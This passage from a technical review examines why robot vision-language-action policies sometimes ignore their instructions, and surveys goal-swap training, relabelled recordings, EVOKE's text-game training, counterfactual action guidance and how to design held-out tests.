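The images alone were nearly enough on RoboCasa and three of the LIBERO suites, but nearly useless on LIBERO-Goal. A policy can therefore often do without the instruction, but this doesn't show that a policy given instructions ignores them. On SimplerEnv, in the last row, the ordinary model succeeded more than half the time, while the vision-only model scored near zero. This is evidence that the ordinary model had not turned into a vision-only policy, since it should then have failed too. Lian and colleagues take the near-zero score as proof that visual shortcuts fail in new surroundings. The instructions in the training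 recordings evidently carried some information about the action, because the training error was over 60% higher without them (0.13 versus 0.08), although Lian and colleagues call the two errors comparable.

The argument also doesn't explain why a network becomes a goal reader rather than a floor reader. As the hallway example showed, both fit the data equally well when the scene predicts the goal, so something other than the data must explain the difference.

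### A cue that the policy never learned

Xie and Alanwar tested this explanation by making the goal predictable from the images. They took the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, in which only the instruction identifies the task, and painted a small square in the corner of every image from the main camera, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images with the OpenVLA-OFT recipe, and fine-tuned a control on the same 428 demonstrations without the squares. Each run lasted about 15,000 steps.

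With the original task's square still in view, the first policy completed the newly instructed task in 92% of 450 swapped episodes, against 93% for the control. If predictability alone determined whether a policy ignores its instruction, this policy would have carried out the scene's original task whatever the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT did on LIBERO-Object. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task the square indicated only 7 to 8% of the time, hardly more than the control's 3 to 6%. Removing the square, or changing it to match the new instruction, made a difference of at most 5 percentage points.

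A purely statistical explanation can't account for this, because the policy kept using the instruction even though the square completely determined it. A policy can ignore a predictable goal, but it won't necessarily do so.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that a policy comes to rely on the cue it can already use most easily when fine-tuning begins. OpenVLA had already learned to connect instructions with actions before this fine-tuning, so it could quickly fit the demonstrations using the instruction, which left little error for the square to reduce. On LIBERO-Object, the layout would have been the easier cue, because the vision encoder already represents objects and their arrangement. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slow to name the green ink of the word "red", a difficulty that children who can't yet read don't have. The idea might also explain why base OpenVLA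 and OpenVLA-OFT depend on the instruction to such different degrees despite learning from the same demonstrations, since their architectures and training methods could favour different cues.

The experiment doesn't show whether the network could learn the squares' colours at all under this recipe. The square took up an eighth of the image's width, and random cropping sometimes trimmed it. No third policy was trained on the squares with blank instructions to check whether the colours could be learned. If the network couldn't learn them, it could not have relied on the square instead of the instruction. Training on the squares with blank instructions first and adding the instructions later would test the head start directly. If the head start matters, the policy should then follow the square after a swap.

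### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues tried to fix the problem without new data. Their training method processes each example twice, once with the instruction hidden from the part of the network that prepares the action, and once with it visible. An extra loss term favours internal action representations from which the instruction is easier to predict than from the image alone. Average success on four SimplerEnv tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

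This gain is in ordinary success with the matching instruction and doesn't measure obedience after a swap. The method can also do little when the image completely determines the instruction, because then no action can make the instruction easier to guess. Breaking the link between scene and goal in that case requires examples that pair the same scene with different goals, each with a suitable action. The three methods below obtain those actions in different ways.

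### Swapping goals between recordings

Training on swapped goals is older than most of the robot policies discussed so far. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind GOAT, applied it to agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings in *Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning*. They take a recorded step, in which action a took the agent from state s to state s′, and keep the action but replace the goal with one from another recording. A program then recomputes the reward r for the new goal.

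Most such steps are poor ways to pursue the new goal, so plain imitation of them would teach the wrong thing. The method relies on value estimates instead:

V(s, g) = r + V(s′, g).

Suppose one recording runs from the front door through a hall to the kitchen, and another runs from the garage through the same hall to the bedroom. No recording runs from the front door to the bedroom, but the first shows that the front door is close to the hall, and the second shows that the hall is close to the bedroom. Also training on the first recording with the goal "bedroom" lets the estimate of how close the bedroom is spread back from the hall to the front door, and the policy learns to favour actions with good estimates. Hindsight relabelling can't make this connection by itself, because it takes the new goal from the same recording.

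Yang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a maze in which each kind of recording links one start to one goal. They tested the agent from a fixed start with three different goals, which amounts to a goal swap. An agent trained without swapped goals reached only one of the three. Adding swapped goals to the training data raised average cumulative reward on their maze benchmark from 34.7 to 58.2.

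The gains were much less consistent elsewhere. With the same learning algorithm, reward rose from 25.3 to 29.1 for pushing an object, but fell on three tasks in which a robot hand turns a block (from 35.0 to 31.7, from 22.7 to 20.5 and from 16.8 to 11.7). The results varied so much between episodes that these falls may be due to chance. The method also assumes that the agent can reach every goal from every state, which is no longer true once the hand drops the block. A goal swapped in after a drop may be invalid, and the agent then learns from a goal that nothing in the data can achieve.

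### New endings for robot recordings

VLAs learn mostly by imitation, so a new instruction doesn't help them without a demonstration of the new behaviour. Glossop and colleagues generate both automatically. At a decision point in a recording, such as when a robot turned right into a hallway, a vision-language model proposes something else the robot could have done, like going to the door on the left. It translates the proposal into a simple command, "turn left". A second, simpler policy turns that command and the camera image into a short sequence of movements, which becomes the new ending of the recording.

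The simpler policy could share the VLA's fault of following the scene instead of the command. Glossop and colleagues reduce that risk by how they label its training data. For navigation, a program derives each command from the robot's recorded movement, so "turn left" is always paired with a left turn, whatever the camera shows. The recordings contain many left and right turns in similar places, and the command distinguishes them.

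They generated 86,000 new action sequences for navigation and tested the resulting VLA with 27 instructions in two indoor settings and a park. It beat a VLA trained without the new endings by 27%, and the gain on a robot arm was also 27%. These must be percentage points, since the paper also describes success as roughly doubling. The arm results fit the predictable-goals explanation well. With only the relevant objects on the table, the two versions did about equally well. With distractors, the ordinary VLA often wavered between two plausible tasks, such as putting something in the pot and putting it on the cloth, and the new version succeeded twice as often.

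Eleven people checked 220 of the alternative navigation instructions used as labels and judged about 70% of them correct. A common fault was an ending that would probably have led to a collision. The training data also contains no images of what the robot would have seen after changing course, so the VLA learns to begin the new task from a familiar view but must generalize to continue it. Glossop and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why success in a hallway fell from 63% to 37% when a person walked in front of the robot, which often failed to return to its task afterwards.

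### Several goals at one fixed state

An agent in a text environment can avoid both problems because it can return to an earlier state and try something else. *EVOKE* uses this to train language-model agents on goal swaps, mainly in ALFWorld, a set of household games played through text. It collects states the agent visits and pairs each one with other goals achievable from there. It then tries candidate actions from that state, taking a few more steps if the effect isn't yet clear. A language model judges from the results which actions advance each goal. For example, placing the order at an online checkout is right if the customer wants to buy now but wrong if they want to change the selection.

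Training raises the scores of the right actions above those of the wrong ones, including wrong actions that the agent currently prefers. The comparison below uses a 3-billion-parameter model on 134 games it had not trained on.

| Training | Other goals included | Learns by | Success | Actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | no | imitation | 60.4% | 25.9 |
| Original goals | no | ranking | 82.8% | 16.0 |
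| Original goals, with as many updates as the full method | no | ranking | 85.9% | 15.3 |
| Same goals and updates as the full method | yes | imitation | 84.3% | 15.0 |
| Full method | yes | ranking | 91.8% | 11.4 |

The fairest estimate of the gain from the added goals is 5.9 points, from 85.9% to 91.8%, because those two versions had the same number of updates. The gain over the second row is 9.0 points, but some of that comes from extra training.

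The added goals didn't clearly help by themselves. Imitating the right actions for all the goals gave 84.3%, slightly less than ranking actions for the original goals alone. The comparison doesn't include a version that imitated the right actions for only the original goals for the same number of updates, so we can't tell whether swaps help imitation at all. The swaps worked best when training also penalized the agent's habitual choice. That fits the idea of a head start, since the agent may not replace a cue it already relies on until following that cue leads to mistakes that are penalized.

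### Strengthening the instruction at run time

The guided trials with cups and baskets used Counterfactual Action Guidance, a method from *When Vision Overrides Language* that leaves the VLA's training as it is. The robot executes

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond),

where a_cond is the action with the instruction and a_uncond the action without it. Suppose the arm would move 2 cm to the right without an instruction and 1 cm to the right when told to fetch something on its left. With ω = 1.5 it moves 0.5 cm to the right, and with ω = 3 it moves 1 cm to the left. Very large values of ω make the movements inaccurate.

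The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction left blank, or from a separate model trained on images alone. The results for π0.5 on the LIBERO-CF benchmark, with ω = 1.5, were:

| Source of a_uncond | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 with a blank instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
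| Separate vision-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

With the vision-only model, the grounding rate rose by 15.5 points. Completions of the original task fell by 24.7 points, but completions of the new one rose by only 8.5, so in many runs the robot presumably abandoned the old task without managing the new one. The imbalance was worse for OpenVLA-OFT, whose completion rate fell from 78.6% to 41.0% on the original tasks and rose only from 0.4% to 2.1% on the new ones.

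The developers acknowledge that guidance can't give the policy a skill it lacks, which may explain some of these unfinished tasks. Guidance also slows each decision on their robot from about 80 milliseconds to about 130.

Fine-tuning π0.5 with some of its instructions removed lowered its grounding rate on the background-object tasks from 39.3% to 9.5%, even with guidance. The researchers tried this because image generators that use a similar formula usually learn from examples in which the text is sometimes missing. But this training still teaches the policy to copy the demonstrator's action when the instruction is missing, so the policy practices inferring the task from the scene. Jang and colleagues instead trained a GR00T policy to hold still when the instruction was missing, and it kept following real instructions.

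### Keeping some swaps out of training

Once a swap is included in training, it can no longer test whether the policy can handle a goal that the scene doesn't suggest. If the training data includes a few demonstrations of "pick up the milk" in the ketchup scene, the policy may succeed at that task because it has memorized one more movement for that scene. It may still reach for the ketchup when someone asks for the salad dressing.

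The experimenter therefore has to set some swaps aside before training. In LIBERO-Object, one could train on three of each scene's five alternative targets and test on the other two, with the split chosen so that every object is a target in several training scenes. Success on the withheld pairs would show that the policy can pursue a familiar goal in a familiar scene where it hasn't practised that goal. Failure would again be ambiguous without independent evidence of competence. The experimenter also needs a control with the same amount of extra training on the original goals, as the table of household games shows.

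To test how the policy behaves somewhere new, each scene should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Consecutive states from one episode are almost identical, so splitting them between the two sets would leave little new to test. Similarly, if one language model writes both the training and test instructions, a high score may partly reflect the policy's familiarity with that model's style, as with training on paraphrases.

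*EVOKE* includes a good example of a withheld test, with 812 pairs of goals drawn from the 134 unseen games. The goals in each pair share a state, a history and a list of available actions, but no useful action. An agent passes a pair only if its highest-scoring action for each goal is right. Random choice passes 0.3% of pairs, and the starting agent passed 19.5%. More than half of the starting agent's errors were "habitual", meaning that the action was right for the other goal. After the full training, habitual errors made up 6.4% of decisions, 4.3 percentage points less than after imitation on the same goals.

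These are single decisions, but the success rates on the same games show that the improvement carries over to whole episodes. The unseen games have the same six kinds of task as the training games, such as cleaning or heating an object. The test therefore covers new rooms and new combinations of state and goal, but probably few goals of an unfamiliar kind.
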